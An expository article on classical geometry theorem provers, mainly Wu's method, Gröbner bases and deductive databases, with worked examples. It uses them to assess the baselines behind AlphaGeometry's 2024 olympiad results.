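# Classical geometry provers as baselines for AI results on olympiad geometry

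## The 2024 AlphaGeometry claim and the geometry provers that came before it

A geometry theorem prover is a computer program that tries to prove statements of Euclidean geometry, such as "the three altitudes of a triangle meet in one point". Researchers have written such programs since the 1950s. The best known is AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024. It combines a language model with an engine that applies rules of geometry. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and that the best earlier method, an algebraic procedure from 1978 called Wu's method, solved 10. Three months later, in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) ran Wu's method on the same problems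 with older software and solved 15.

The size of this step matters because AlphaGeometry appears near the start of most accounts of AI at the olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a report on training language models for olympiad mathematics, lists it first among the systems that achieved AI's first competitive results there. Later in 2024, its successor and a second DeepMind system together came within one point of a gold medal, and in 2025 language models that write proofs in ordinary prose reached gold level. How fast this progress looks depends partly on what programs could do before January 2024.

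### The contest

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for students who have not entered university. It began in 1959 among eastern European countries, and more than 100 countries now send teams of up to six. Contestants work alone on three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum score of 42. Roughly half the contestants win a medal, and the organisers set the cut-offs so that the ratio of gold to silver to bronze medals is about 1:2:3.

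The problems come from algebra, number theory, combinatorics and geometry. Two of the six are typically geometry, according to *AlphaGeometry*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, so a program that handles only geometry can attempt a third of the exam. Most of the geometry problems are in classical plane geometry. The solver is given some points, lines and circles and must prove, for example, that two lengths or angles are equal, that three points lie on one line, or that four lie on one circle. A minority of the geometry problems involve inequalities or counting arguments, which AlphaGeometry's input language cannot express.

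### Two families of prover

An algebraic prover gives every point a pair of coordinates and turns the theorem into polynomial equations. If A has coordinates (a₁, a₂), and B, C and D likewise, then "AB is perpendicular to CD" becomes

(b₁ − a₁)(d₁ − c₁) + (b₂ − a₂)(d₂ − c₂) = 0.

Each hypothesis yields an equation of this sort, and so does the conclusion. The prover then has to determine algebraically whether the conclusion's equation holds whenever the hypotheses' equations do. Wu's 1978 method does this by eliminating variables one at a time. Another approach uses Gröbner bases, a general technique for simplifying systems of polynomials.

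Algebraic provers are attractive because they are guaranteed to decide any theorem built from equalities, given enough time and memory. Trinh and colleagues accept that in theory both methods can decide all 30 of their test problems. In practice, the computation may need more time or memory than is available. In *A Review and Prospect of Readable Machine Proofs for Geometry Theorems*, Jiang and Zhang (2012) describe intermediate polynomials with hundreds and sometimes thousands of terms, in which nobody can see any geometry. *Proof-checking Euclid* (2017) notes that Wu's method also cannot handle inequalities or the claim that one point lies between two others.

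A rule-based prover, also called search-based or synthetic, works without coordinates. It applies a list of rules, such as "if M and N are the midpoints of AB and AC, then MN is parallel to BC", to known facts to try to reach the conclusion. If it succeeds, it produces a step-by-step proof that a student could follow. But it can fail on a true theorem if the proof needs a rule that isn't on the list or a point that isn't in the diagram. Geometers call a point added to help with a proof an auxiliary point. There are infinitely many points one could add, and researchers have worked on how to choose useful ones since the field's first program.

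### From Gelernter's machine to JGEX

That first program was the Geometry Machine, which Herbert Gelernter and colleagues described in 1959. It was rule-based and worked backwards from the conclusion to statements that would imply it. To keep the search small, it measured a numerical drawing of the problem and discarded any intermediate goal that was false there. According to Jiang and Zhang, it proved more than 50 school-level theorems on an IBM 704 computer. One of the hardest was that, in a trapezoid ABCD with AB parallel to CD, the line through the midpoints of the diagonals bisects side AD. The machine proved this only after a person added an auxiliary point to the diagram. Geometry programs have been compared with human students since this first one. *Proof-checking Euclid* records a claim that Gelernter's system matched "all but the best" high school geometry students.

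In 1951 the logician Alfred Tarski published an algebraic procedure that decides every statement of elementary geometry, including those with inequalities, but it was far too slow for theorems of any interest. In 1977 the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsun found a practical, much faster procedure for theorems that involve only equalities, which he published in 1978. His *Basic principles of mechanical theorem proving in elementary geometries* builds the method on a theory of polynomials by the American mathematician J. F. Ritt. It illustrates the method's use on a computer with Morley's theorem, a famously awkward result about the lines that cut a triangle's angles into thirds.

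In the 1980s Shang-Ching Chou, then at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote the programs that made the method well known outside China. Jiang and Zhang credit Chou's prover with proving 512 non-trivial theorems. No rule-based prover came near that number at the time; they write that after almost 30 years, computers had produced readable proofs of only some very simple statements.

Rule-based provers recovered in the 1990s, largely through Chou's later work with Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang. In 1996 they published the full-angle method, which uses a kind of angle between lines that reduces the number of cases the prover must handle separately. Their deductive database, whose main journal paper appeared in 2000, applies a fixed list of rules to the facts of a diagram until nothing new follows. They built both methods into a program called Geometry Expert (GEX). According to Jiang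 and Zhang, it proved more than 150 difficult theorems, including Miquel's five-circle theorem, on which algebraic provers tend to run out of memory. By 2000, neither the rule-based nor the algebraic family was better across the board. GEX also had more than thirty rules for adding auxiliary points and proved about forty theorems using them, but it found no suitable points for classical results such as the theorems of Pappus and Desargues.

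According to an account posted by the University of Texas at Austin (2005), the drawing half of GEX relied on a Linux component that distributions dropped after 2000, and from then on its makers could not meet requests for copies. They rewrote the program in Java. A short 2011 paper describes the result, Java Geometry Expert (JGEX), a free program, then still in beta, that contains Wu's method, the deductive database and other provers. JGEX supplied the older methods in the 2024 comparison.

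### The claim of January 2024

Trinh and colleagues published their paper in *Nature* on 17 January 2024. In the abstract, they report that AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems, compared with ten for the "previous best method", and performed close to the level of an average IMO gold medallist. Google DeepMind repeated both figures the same day, adding that the average gold medallist solved 25.9 problems and that AlphaGeometry had kept to the contest's time limit.

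AlphaGeometry first uses a rule-based engine to derive everything it can from the problem statement. If the conclusion is not among the results, a language model proposes one auxiliary point and the engine runs again with that point added. This repeats until the proof is complete or the program reaches a set number of rounds. For example, the engine alone cannot prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, but it can once the model adds D, the midpoint of BC. The language model is small, with about 151 million parameters. Its developers trained it from scratch on 100 million theorems and proofs, none written by people, which they generated by running the engine on random diagrams. The engine combines a new version of the deductive database (DD) with what the developers call algebraic reasoning (AR), which combines linear equations between angles, ratios and lengths. Unlike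 the algebraic provers described above, AR does not use coordinates or eliminate polynomials.

AlphaGeometry's proofs are also readable, which was part of the claim. The coach of the United States team recommended full marks for its solutions to the geometry problems of 2000 and 2015. Evan Chen, a coach and former gold medallist who evaluated a selection of the proofs for Google DeepMind, contrasted them with the "pages and pages of tedious algebra calculation" that a coordinate program would produce. Anyone who wants a proof that a student can learn from therefore has a reason to prefer AlphaGeometry to Wu's method whatever the totals are, but the comparison of 25 with 10 counts only solved problems.

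The paper's main table gives results for ten programs, along with two versions of AlphaGeometry that each skip a stage of the model's training.

| Program | What it is | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method | algebraic prover | 10 |
| Gröbner basis | algebraic prover | 4 |
| GPT-4 | general language model of 2023, writing whole proofs in prose | 0 |
| Full-angle method | rule-based prover | 2 |
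| DD | rule-based prover | 7 |
| DD + human-designed heuristics | DD with fixed rules for adding auxiliary points | 9 |
| DD+AR | AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| DD+AR + GPT-4 | the engine, with GPT-4 proposing auxiliary points | 15 |
| DD+AR + human-designed heuristics | the engine, with fixed rules for adding auxiliary points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | the engine, with its own trained language model | 25 |
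| AlphaGeometry without pretraining | model trained only on proofs that use auxiliary points | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning | model without the extra training on such proofs | 23 |

The abstract and the announcement compare AlphaGeometry's 25 solved problems with an earlier prover's 10. The paper's results table also lists a program with no neural network that solved 18. Trinh and colleagues openly call it the "strongest baseline" in their results section, and they gave it 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half per problem to match AlphaGeometry's computing budget. But the 18 appears in neither the abstract nor the announcement, so most readers saw only the 10.

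There is a fair case for using 10 as the baseline. The program that solved 18 did not exist until AlphaGeometry's developers built it. Its auxiliary-point rules came from Chou and colleagues, but AR was new, and the old engine solved 9 with the same rules. Wu's method had the best score of the programs in the table that anyone could have run in 2023, so "25 against 10" is an accurate comparison with earlier programs, provided the 10 itself is sound.

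The gain of fifteen problems greatly overstates what the language model added. The program with fixed rules already solves 18 problems, which accounts for eight of the fifteen and leaves seven for the model. The developers instead start from DD at 7, credit AR with seven more problems and the model with another eleven, which brings them to 25. Their figure of eleven compares the model with adding no auxiliary points, while the figure of seven compares it with adding them by rules that people wrote decades ago. Both figures are correct, but the second better shows what learning contributed. The fixed-rule result also bears on the paper's claim that AlphaGeometry was the first program to surpass the average IMO contestant at plane geometry. Sinha and colleagues quote that average as 15.2 problems on this set, which AR and a list of fixed rules were enough to pass.

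AlphaGeometry's lead is smaller on easier problems. Trinh and colleagues also tested the programs on 231 problems drawn from textbooks, regional contests and famous theorems. AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% of them, the engine with fixed rules 92.2%, and Wu's method 75%. The ranking is the same as on the olympiad problems, but AlphaGeometry's lead over the fixed-rule engine is under 7 percentage points, compared with 23 on the olympiad set. AlphaGeometry's solve rate on olympiad problems is lower when the problems left out of that set are counted. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry solved 54% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, including those its language could not express, and that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84%.

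### What a baseline is for

A baseline is an earlier method or program whose score researchers compare with a new system's. Without one, readers can't tell whether 25 out of 30 is an advance, since any competent program might have been able to solve those problems for decades. Researchers use baselines for two purposes that are easily confused. The first is to find out what has become newly possible, which requires a comparison with the best existing program, run as well as its users know how. The second is to find out how much a part of the new system contributes to its score, which requires testing the system with that part removed or replaced. The score of 10 is a baseline for the first purpose, and the score of 18 is a baseline for the second.

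The first kind has a weakness that the second mostly avoids. A new system gets months of its developers' attention, while the old program often gets a single run as its makers left it, so any fault in the old software looks like progress by the new system. Geometry was especially prone to this problem. Trinh and colleagues wrote that computer algebra's methodology "is not of interest to AI research", because the field looks for more human-like and general ways to prove theorems. That is a reasonable preference, but it gave AI researchers little reason to maintain or speed up an algebraic prover. To test Wu's method, they ran one existing implementation and counted a success whenever it reached a verdict within 48 hours. Since the method can in theory decide all 30 problems, its score of 10 must reflect the implementation, its input and the machine it ran on at least as much as Wu's mathematics.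 Sinha and colleagues, who worked with JGEX, complained that the few available implementations were slow and offered too few constructions for stating problems.

The jump from 10 to 25 therefore came partly from a language model that had learned where to put auxiliary points, partly from AR, which is ordinary engineering with linear equations, and partly from auxiliary-point rules that had been in print for years. The jump may also be overstated by an unknown amount, if older programs could already solve more than 10 of these problems and nobody had run them properly.

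## Wu's method: proving a theorem by eliminating variables

Wu's method starts with a theorem's hypotheses and conclusion written as polynomials. The prover rearranges the hypotheses so that each one introduces a single new unknown, then divides the conclusion by them in turn. If the final remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except perhaps for some special figures that the prover lists. A run can still fail on a theorem that the method could in theory decide.

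### Coordinates and equations

The example is a school theorem: the diagonals of a parallelogram bisect each other. Elias (2006), in *Automated Geometric Theorem Proving*, also uses it to introduce the method. Let the parallelogram be ABCD and let its diagonals AC and BD meet at E. Sliding or turning the figure changes no lengths or angles, so A can sit at the origin and B on the horizontal axis:

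A = (0, 0), B = (u₁, 0), D = (u₂, u₃), C = (x₁, x₂), E = (x₃, x₄).

The letter u marks a parameter, a freely chosen coordinate. The letter x marks a dependent variable, whose value follows from the hypotheses once the parameters have values. Here, A, B and D determine C and E completely. A point that only has to lie on a given line has one coordinate of each kind. Marić, Petrović and colleagues (2012), in *Formalization and Implementation of Algebraic Methods in Geometry*, warn that the free coordinate must be chosen carefully, since the height of a point on a horizontal line is fixed.

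The hypotheses become four equations.

| Hypothesis | Equation |
|---|---|
| DC is parallel to AB | h₁ = x₂ − u₃ = 0 |
| BC is parallel to AD | h₂ = u₃(x₁ − u₁) − u₂x₂ = 0 |
| E is on line AC | h₃ = x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ = 0 |
| E is on line BD | h₄ = (u₂ − u₁)x₄ − u₃(x₃ − u₁) = 0 |

The conclusion is that E is equally far from A and C. By Pythagoras, x₃² + x₄² = (x₁ − x₃)² + (x₂ − x₄)², which simplifies to

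g = x₁² − 2x₁x₃ + x₂² − 2x₂x₄ = 0.

The claim that E also bisects BD is a second equation, which the prover handles separately in the same way.

### Pseudo-division

The main tool is a variant of long division. Ordinary division of polynomials breaks down when the coefficients are themselves polynomials, because it creates fractions. Dividing y² by uy − 1, for example, requires 1/u. Pseudo-division avoids this by first multiplying the dividend by the divisor's leading coefficient, as many times as necessary. If p is the dividend, f the divisor and c the coefficient of the highest power of y in f, the result is

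cˢp = qf + r,

where q is the quotient, s counts the multiplications, and the remainder r has a lower degree in y than f does. In the small example, u²y² = (uy + 1)(uy − 1) + 1, so the remainder is 1.

Suppose f is a hypothesis, so f = 0 in every figure under consideration. Then cˢp = r in those figures, so if r is zero and c is not, p must be zero. The whole method relies on this inference, and its special cases come from the requirement that c is not zero.

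### Putting the hypotheses in triangular form

The prover can use the hypotheses one at a time only if they are in triangular form, meaning that the first equation contains x₁ and no other dependent variable, the second introduces x₂, the third x₃, and so on. The four equations above are not in this form because h₃ and h₄ each contain both x₃ and x₄.

Pseudo-division can fix this. Using h₁ to replace x₂ by u₃ in h₂ leaves an equation for x₁ alone. Eliminating x₄ between h₃ and h₄, and then removing x₁ and x₂ with the equations already found, leaves an equation for x₃. Up to sign, the triangular system is

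f₁ = u₃(x₁ − u₁ − u₂)
f₂ = x₂ − u₃
f₃ = u₁u₃(2x₃ − u₁ − u₂)
f₄ = x₁x₄ − x₂x₃.

For larger systems, Wu's method uses a procedure due to Ritt. The prover picks the simplest polynomials in its collection that form a chain with rising variables, pseudo-divides the others by that chain, and adds any non-zero remainders to the collection. It repeats this with a new chain until every remainder is zero. Elias proves that this always stops, because each new chain ranks strictly below the last and the rank cannot keep falling forever.

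### Dividing the conclusion

The prover now divides g by the triangular system, starting with the last variable. The leading coefficient of f₄ in x₄ is x₁, so the first division gives

x₁g = −2x₂f₄ + R₃, with R₃ = (x₁² + x₂²)(x₁ − 2x₃).

The variable x₄ has gone. Dividing R₃ by f₃, whose leading coefficient in x₃ is 2u₁u₃, removes x₃:

2u₁u₃R₃ = −2(x₁² + x₂²)f₃ + R₂, with R₂ = 2u₁u₃(x₁² + x₂²)(x₁ − u₁ − u₂).

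Dividing by f₂ amounts to replacing x₂ by u₃, which gives R₁ = 2u₁u₃(x₁² + u₃²)(x₁ − u₁ − u₂). This is exactly 2u₁(x₁² + u₃²) times f₁, so the final remainder is zero. Putting the four divisions together gives a single identity:

2u₁u₃x₁·g = 2u₁(x₁² + u₃²)·f₁ + 2u₁u₃(x₂ + u₃)(x₁ − u₁ − u₂)·f₂ − 2(x₁² + x₂²)·f₃ − 4u₁u₃x₂·f₄.

In any parallelogram all four f's are zero, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side must then be zero too, so g = 0 unless 2u₁u₃x₁ = 0.

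### Non-degeneracy conditions

The proof therefore holds if u₁, u₃ and x₁ are all non-zero. The prover obtains these non-degeneracy conditions by collecting the leading coefficients of the triangular system. Two of them exclude figures in which the theorem is false.

If u₃ = 0, then A, B, C and D lie on one line, both diagonals are that same line, and E can be anywhere on it. For example, A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (3, 0), D = (2, 0) and E = (0, 0) satisfy all four hypotheses, but g = 9. If u₁ = 0 and u₃ ≠ 0, then A and B coincide, and the hypotheses force C and D to coincide too. The diagonals are again a single line, and E can be anywhere on it.

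The condition x₁ ≠ 0, by contrast, excludes valid parallelograms in which C is directly above or below A. One example is A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 1), D = (−1, 1), whose diagonals bisect each other at (0, ½). The condition appears only because the prover used the equation of line AC, x₁x₄ = x₂x₃, to eliminate x₄. When AC is vertical, x₁ = 0, so x₄ drops out of the equation and cannot be determined from it.

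A different elimination avoids the problem. Subtracting h₄ from h₃ and substituting the known values of x₁ and x₂ gives u₁(2x₄ − u₃) = 0, so x₄ = u₃/2 whether or not AC is vertical. If this equation replaces f₄, the prover needs only the conditions u₁ ≠ 0 and u₃ ≠ 0.

Such artefacts can be hard to spot in a program's output. When Elias ran the theorem in the computer algebra system Maple, the last condition was 2u₁²u₃³ + 2u₁u₂u₃³ ≠ 0. This contains the two real conditions and the spurious one, which become visible only after factoring the expression as 2u₁u₃³(u₁ + u₂) and recalling that u₁ + u₂ = x₁.

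Marić and colleagues give a less trivial example, Simson's theorem, which states that the feet of the perpendiculars from a point on a triangle's circumcircle to its three sides lie on one line. In their coordinates, Wu's method returns a condition that rules out triangles with a right angle at B, although the theorem holds for those too. They prove the right-angled case by running the method again with C placed on the perpendicular to AB through B from the start. So the conditions are sufficient for the theorem but not always necessary. Their software also tries to translate each condition back into geometry by testing whether some relation between the points has the same polynomial, but it doesn't always find one.

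Wu regarded the non-degeneracy conditions as an advantage over traditional proofs. In a 1982 paper reprinted in *Selected Works of Wen-Tsun Wu* (2008), he argued that theorems of elementary geometry are usually true only for non-degenerate figures and that textbooks rarely state this. A traditional proof applies earlier theorems repeatedly, and the writer should rule out their unstated exceptions each time. Wu thought this practically impossible for even a moderately complex theorem. An algebraic prover lists its conditions automatically, though it sometimes lists too many.

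### What the remainder establishes

Wu's method tests whether a theorem is generically true, meaning that it holds for all figures except degenerate ones. It does this over the complex numbers, so the coordinates may involve the square root of −1. Ordinary figures have real coordinates, and every real number is also a complex number, so a proof over the complex numbers covers them too.

The reverse can fail because the method works over the complex numbers. If the distance between two points is zero, then (b₁ − a₁)² + (b₂ − a₂)² = 0. This forces the points to coincide if their coordinates are real, but not if they are complex, since 1² + i² = 0. The lecture slides *Geometric theorem proving* note that some of the conditions the method produces look unfamiliar because they exclude lines perpendicular to themselves, which do not exist in Euclidean geometry. A theorem that is true for every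 real figure but false for some complex ones leaves a non-zero remainder, so the prover fails to prove it. Marić and colleagues credit Wu with seeing that remarkably many geometry theorems remain true over the complex numbers, so the method loses little by working there, and it avoids the slowness of Tarski's procedure for the real numbers.

A non-zero remainder can be informative. One of Wu's own examples, in the *Selected Works*, is the false claim that if three angles A₁, A₂ and A₃ add up to 180°, then

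cos 2A₁ + cos 2A₂ + cos 2A₃ + 4 cos A₁ cos A₂ cos A₃ = 0.

The remainder is −1. This refutes the claim and also supplies the correction, since the left-hand side always equals −1.

But a non-zero remainder does not always mean that the theorem is false, even over the complex numbers, because the hypotheses may describe several kinds of figure at once. For example, the equations x₁² = u₁ and x₂² = u₁ allow both x₂ = x₁ and x₂ = −x₁. The conclusion x₂ = x₁ leaves a non-zero remainder, although it holds throughout one of the two families. The complete version of Wu's method splits such a system, called reducible, into irreducible parts, one for each family, and divides the conclusion by each. To find the parts, the prover has to factor polynomials whose coefficients involve the roots of earlier equations, which Elias describes as often the hardest part of the computation. The simple version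 triangulates once and divides once, without splitting. It is incomplete, but Elias cites Chou's experience that more than one non-degenerate family very rarely appears.

Feuerbach's theorem is one of the exceptions. It states that the circle through the midpoints of a triangle's sides touches the inscribed circle and the three escribed circles, each of which lies outside the triangle and touches one side and the extensions of the other two. When Wu set up the theorem using the lengths of the sides, the hypotheses split into four cases, one for the inscribed circle and one for each escribed circle. In each case, the equation for one kind of contact, internal or external, gave remainder zero and the equation for the other did not. Wu remarked that one could multiply the two equations together to state only that the circles touch.

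The method cannot tell inside from outside because it cannot handle inequalities. Often this does no harm, because the theorem needs no such condition, but sometimes it makes a proof impossible. Elias describes the theorem that if one builds an equilateral triangle outward on each side of ABC, the lines joining each new vertex to the opposite corner of ABC meet in one point. The equations for an equilateral triangle also hold when it is folded inward over ABC. If some triangles point outward and others inward, the three lines generally do not meet in one point, so a direct translation of the theorem is false and the prover cannot prove it. Someone has to notice the unstated condition and restate the problem.

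### Why the polynomials grow

The parallelogram proof fits on a page, but longer problems often exceed a computer's memory because pseudo-division makes the polynomials grow. Each step multiplies every term of the dividend by the divisor's leading coefficient, which may be a long polynomial. If the leading coefficient has 10 terms and the dividend has 100, the product has up to 1,000 terms before anything cancels. The result becomes the dividend for the next step. During triangulation, it can also become a divisor, and its long leading coefficient then multiplies other polynomials.

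Some of this growth appears even in the parallelogram example. The last polynomial in Elias's triangular system is u₁u₃³(u₁ + u₂)(2x₄ − u₃). It contributes only the fact that x₄ = u₃/2, but it has degree six because the program does not remove common factors. For Pascal's theorem, about six points on a circle, Elias starts from eleven hypotheses with at most six terms each, and one polynomial in the triangular system has 30 terms. For Pappus's theorem, Elias omits the system because it is too large to print. All this growth happens before the prover starts dividing the conclusion.

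The number of possible terms in a polynomial rises steeply with the number of variables and the degree. A polynomial in 20 variables can have 10,626 terms if its degree is at most four, and more than three million if its degree is at most eight. Twenty variables is not many for an olympiad problem, since ten points without special positions have 20 coordinates. Most polynomials have far fewer terms than the maximum, but a prover must store whatever terms appear in the intermediate polynomials, even if they all cancel to leave a final remainder of zero.

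Their size depends heavily on how someone writes the problem down. Marić and colleagues illustrate this with the theorem that the line joining the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side. In general coordinates the statement has six parameters. With one end of the third side at the origin and the other on the horizontal axis, it has three, and the conclusion is almost immediate. They add that the choice of points to place there can affect how quickly the prover finds a proof and, with the simple version of Wu's method, whether it finds one at all. A poor choice of coordinates, or of the order in which the prover eliminates the variables, can make it run out of time on a provable theorem.

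Faster hardware can only partly offset this growth. In *Proving olympiad geometry theorems on a superconducting quantum processor*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a quantum computer to run the pseudo-divisions for a simple theorem about the diagonals of a square. However, an ordinary computer had prepared the polynomial values in advance, and the experiment showed no gain in speed.

### Gröbner bases

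The other algebraic prover in the AlphaGeometry comparison uses Gröbner bases. A Gröbner basis is a set of polynomials equivalent to the original hypotheses, chosen so that dividing a polynomial by it leaves remainder zero exactly when that polynomial is a combination of the hypotheses. The standard algorithm, which Bruno Buchberger devised, takes pairs of polynomials, combines them so that their leading terms cancel, and adds whatever remains to the set. It stops when no pair yields anything new.

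A proof of this kind is usually by contradiction. The prover adds a new variable y and the equation yg = 1, which can hold only if g is not zero. If the hypotheses and this equation contradict each other, the Gröbner basis reduces to the single polynomial 1, and the theorem follows.

Elias tried this on the parallelogram and it failed. The hypotheses have four families of solutions, and only one consists of proper parallelograms. In the other three, all the points lie on one line, or A coincides with B and C with D, or A coincides with C and B with D. The conclusion is false for some of these degenerate figures, so there is no contradiction to find. The user has to exclude them first, for example by adding the equation zu₁u₃ = 1, which forces u₁ and u₃ to be non-zero. The theorem then follows, and the spurious condition x₁ ≠ 0 does not arise. Some provers instead treat the parameters as ordinary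 numbers and allow division by them. Marić and colleagues explain that the non-degeneracy conditions are then that the denominators produced during the computation are non-zero.

The main difference is that a Gröbner basis preserves everything the hypotheses imply, including their consequences for degenerate figures, while Wu's method covers only the generic case. Preserving this extra information takes a lot of computation, which in the worst case grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. Elias notes that Wu's method is often faster because it was designed for geometry. The AlphaGeometry comparison fits this pattern, though a difference between two programs is weak evidence about their underlying methods.

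### Shorter algebraic proofs

Researchers have also looked for algebraic methods whose output a person can read. The area method of Chou, Gao and Zhang uses no coordinates. It expresses the conclusion using quantities such as the signed area of a triangle and the ratio of two parallel segments, then eliminates the points one at a time, in reverse order of construction. In the parallelogram, E is the last point. A standard rule for intersections replaces the ratio of AE to EC with the ratio of the areas of triangles ABD and CBD. These areas are equal, so AE = EC. Narboux's *A Decision Procedure for Geometry in Coq* implements a version that produces short, readable proofs. According to Marić and colleagues, the area method still has to handle extremely complex expressions on many harder theorems.

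More recently, Kovács and Peng (2025), in *Automated proving in planar geometry based on the complex number identity method*, automated a technique that olympiad contestants use by hand, in which each point is represented by one complex number. The line through P and Q is parallel to the line through R and S if (P − Q)/(R − S) is a real number. For example, if E, F, G and H are the midpoints of sides AB, BC, CD and DA of any quadrilateral ABCD, then E − F = (A − C)/2 and G − H = (C − A)/2. Their ratio is −1, which is real, so EF is parallel to GH.

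For harder theorems, the program names each expression that the hypotheses make real, eliminates the points with a Gröbner basis, and looks for an equation that forces the conclusion's expression to be real too. The elimination can be slow, but the resulting proof is often a single short identity. Kovács and Peng built a prototype into GeoGebra Discovery, an experimental version of the teaching program GeoGebra, and tried it on 353 test cases, some of them intentionally false. It handled 20 properly. In 263 cases, the prototype lacked full support for some step of the construction, so those cases do not measure how well the method works. Of the other 90, 49 exceeded the 20-second limit, so slow elimination remains a problem even though the output is readable.

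### Certificates and proof assistants

Wu's method produces a yes or no, a list of conditions, and an algebraic certificate. The certificate is an identity like the one found above for the parallelogram, in which a multiple of the conclusion equals a combination of the hypotheses. The f's in the parallelogram identity are themselves combinations of the original h's, such as f₁ = h₂ + u₂h₁. A student would learn no geometry from a certificate, but it is a proof. Finding the multipliers may take hours of elimination, but anyone can then check the proof by expanding both sides and comparing terms.

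This makes certificates well suited to proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof with a small, trusted core called a kernel. The program that finds the certificate can be fast and complicated, and can even contain errors, because the kernel will reject a false identity. By 2012, researchers had used the proof assistant Coq to check certificates that outside programs had found with Wu's method and with Gröbner bases.

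Those checks covered the algebra but not the translation from geometry into algebra. Marić and colleagues point out that the usual equation for "AB is parallel to CD" also holds when A and B are the same point, so a correct certificate may prove a slightly different statement from the one in the textbook. They used another proof assistant, Isabelle, to prove that their translation into polynomials is sound, meaning that a statement is true in the coordinate plane if the conclusion's polynomials are zero whenever the construction's polynomials are. They left the link to geometry built from axioms, as in Euclid, for later work.

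Certificates are now also used in systems based on language models. *MECHGEO* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates geometry problems into the language of the proof assistant Lean and then tries to prove them. A language model plans the proof and divides it into smaller goals, keeping some in geometric form and turning others into polynomials. When Lean's own tools cannot prove a polynomial goal q = 0 from hypotheses p₁ = 0, p₂ = 0 and so on, the system uses an outside algebra program, Singular or SymPy, to find multipliers c₁, c₂ and so on such that q = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + …. Lean's kernel then checks the identity.

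Dividing the proof into parts first also limits how large the polynomials grow. For one problem from the 2008 olympiad, translating everything at once would have given 16 quadratic equations in 22 variables. Dividing the proof gave eight small systems instead, each with at most 10 variables.

Shen and colleagues measured how much the system depends on outside algebra. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the language model and two hours per problem, it proved 73 of 231 statements. It proved 29 without the outside algebra programs, and 19 when the library that turns geometry into polynomials was also removed. More than half of the 73 proofs therefore depended on the kind of computer algebra that geometry provers have used for decades. With a stronger language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, the system proved 175 of the 231, but the paper reports no run of that version without the algebra programs, so its dependence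 on them is unknown.

The same experiments support Wu's complaint about unstated exceptions. Three experts compared 200 machine-translated statements with the original problems and accepted 157 as faithful. The prover then found counterexamples to 22 of those 157, which revealed missing non-degeneracy conditions or requirements about the order of points. One faulty translation, of a 2007 olympiad problem involving a parallelogram, omitted the condition that A, B and C do not lie on one line. The counterexample was a flat parallelogram, the case u₃ = 0 above. In Lean, the statement must include such a condition before the proof can succeed, whereas Wu's method can start without it and return it with the proof.

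## Deductive databases and the angle-chasing engine added in 2024

AlphaGeometry's engine is rule-based, so it avoids the large polynomials of Wu's method. It alternates between a deductive database (DD) and algebraic reasoning (AR). AR automates angle chasing, the olympiad technique of combining known equal angles to find new ones.

### Facts, rules and the fixed point

A fact in the database is a short statement about named points. Chervonyi and colleagues list nine kinds for AlphaGeometry: equal lengths, perpendicular lines, parallel lines, three points on one line, four points on one circle, equal angles, equal ratios, an angle with a given value, and a ratio with a given value.

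A rule has the form "if P₁, P₂, …, Pₖ hold, then Q holds". The list that Chou, Gao and Zhang published in 2000 has 75 rules. JGEX also uses this one:

if FD = FE, G is the midpoint of DE, and F, G and D are not on one line, then FG is perpendicular to DE.

The program starts with a list of the facts in the problem statement. It takes each new fact in turn, tries every rule that could use it together with the facts it already has, and adds any new conclusions to the list. It always reaches a fixed point, where no rule produces anything new, because a finite number of points allows only a finite number of facts. For the theorem that the line joining the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side, JGEX reaches the fixed point in 0.002 seconds.

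If the conclusion is among the facts at the fixed point, the program has proved the theorem. If not, the theorem may still be true.

DD works forwards from the premises without using the conclusion to guide its search, whereas Gelernter's machine worked backwards from the conclusion. DD therefore derives many irrelevant facts and has to store them compactly. Ten points can determine 45 lines, which form 990 pairs, and there are almost 490,000 ways to choose two of those pairs and check whether they make equal angles. AlphaGeometry's version of DD saves work by attaching equal objects to a shared node in a graph, so once a = b and b = c are in the graph, a = c follows without a separate rule.

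What DD can prove depends heavily on its list of rules. Baeta and Quaresma (2023), in *Towards a geometry deductive database prover*, rebuilt the method from the 2000 paper and had to correct some rules with inconsistent notation. They also found that JGEX, the only existing implementation they knew of, uses a different list. The published rules cannot prove some of the examples that come with JGEX, partly because they lack the midpoint rule above. A score for DD is therefore a score for a particular program with a particular list of rules.

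### Checking conditions in a drawing

The midpoint rule requires that F, G and D are not on one line. DD's rules derive positive facts, such as that three points are on a line, and can rarely prove that they are not. The program instead checks such conditions numerically, by giving every point coordinates that fit the hypotheses and measuring the resulting drawing.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* that the engine already assumes numerical values for every object in the figure. Its proof applies to figures arranged like the drawing, and a different arrangement may need a different proof. Wu's method instead returns its non-degeneracy conditions as formulas. AlphaGeometry2's proofs state the checks explicitly, with separate kinds of fact for "A and B are different points", "these two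 triangles have the same orientation" and "AB is shorter than CD".

### Angles as linear equations

AR assigns each line a variable for its direction, which is the angle between the line and the horizontal. It measures directions modulo 180°, since turning a line by 180° leaves it unchanged. If d(AB) is the direction of AB, the angle between two lines is the difference of their directions, and the fact that angles ABC and XYZ are equal becomes

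d(AB) − d(BC) − d(XY) + d(YZ) = 0.

Parallel lines have equal directions, and perpendicular lines have directions that differ by 90°.

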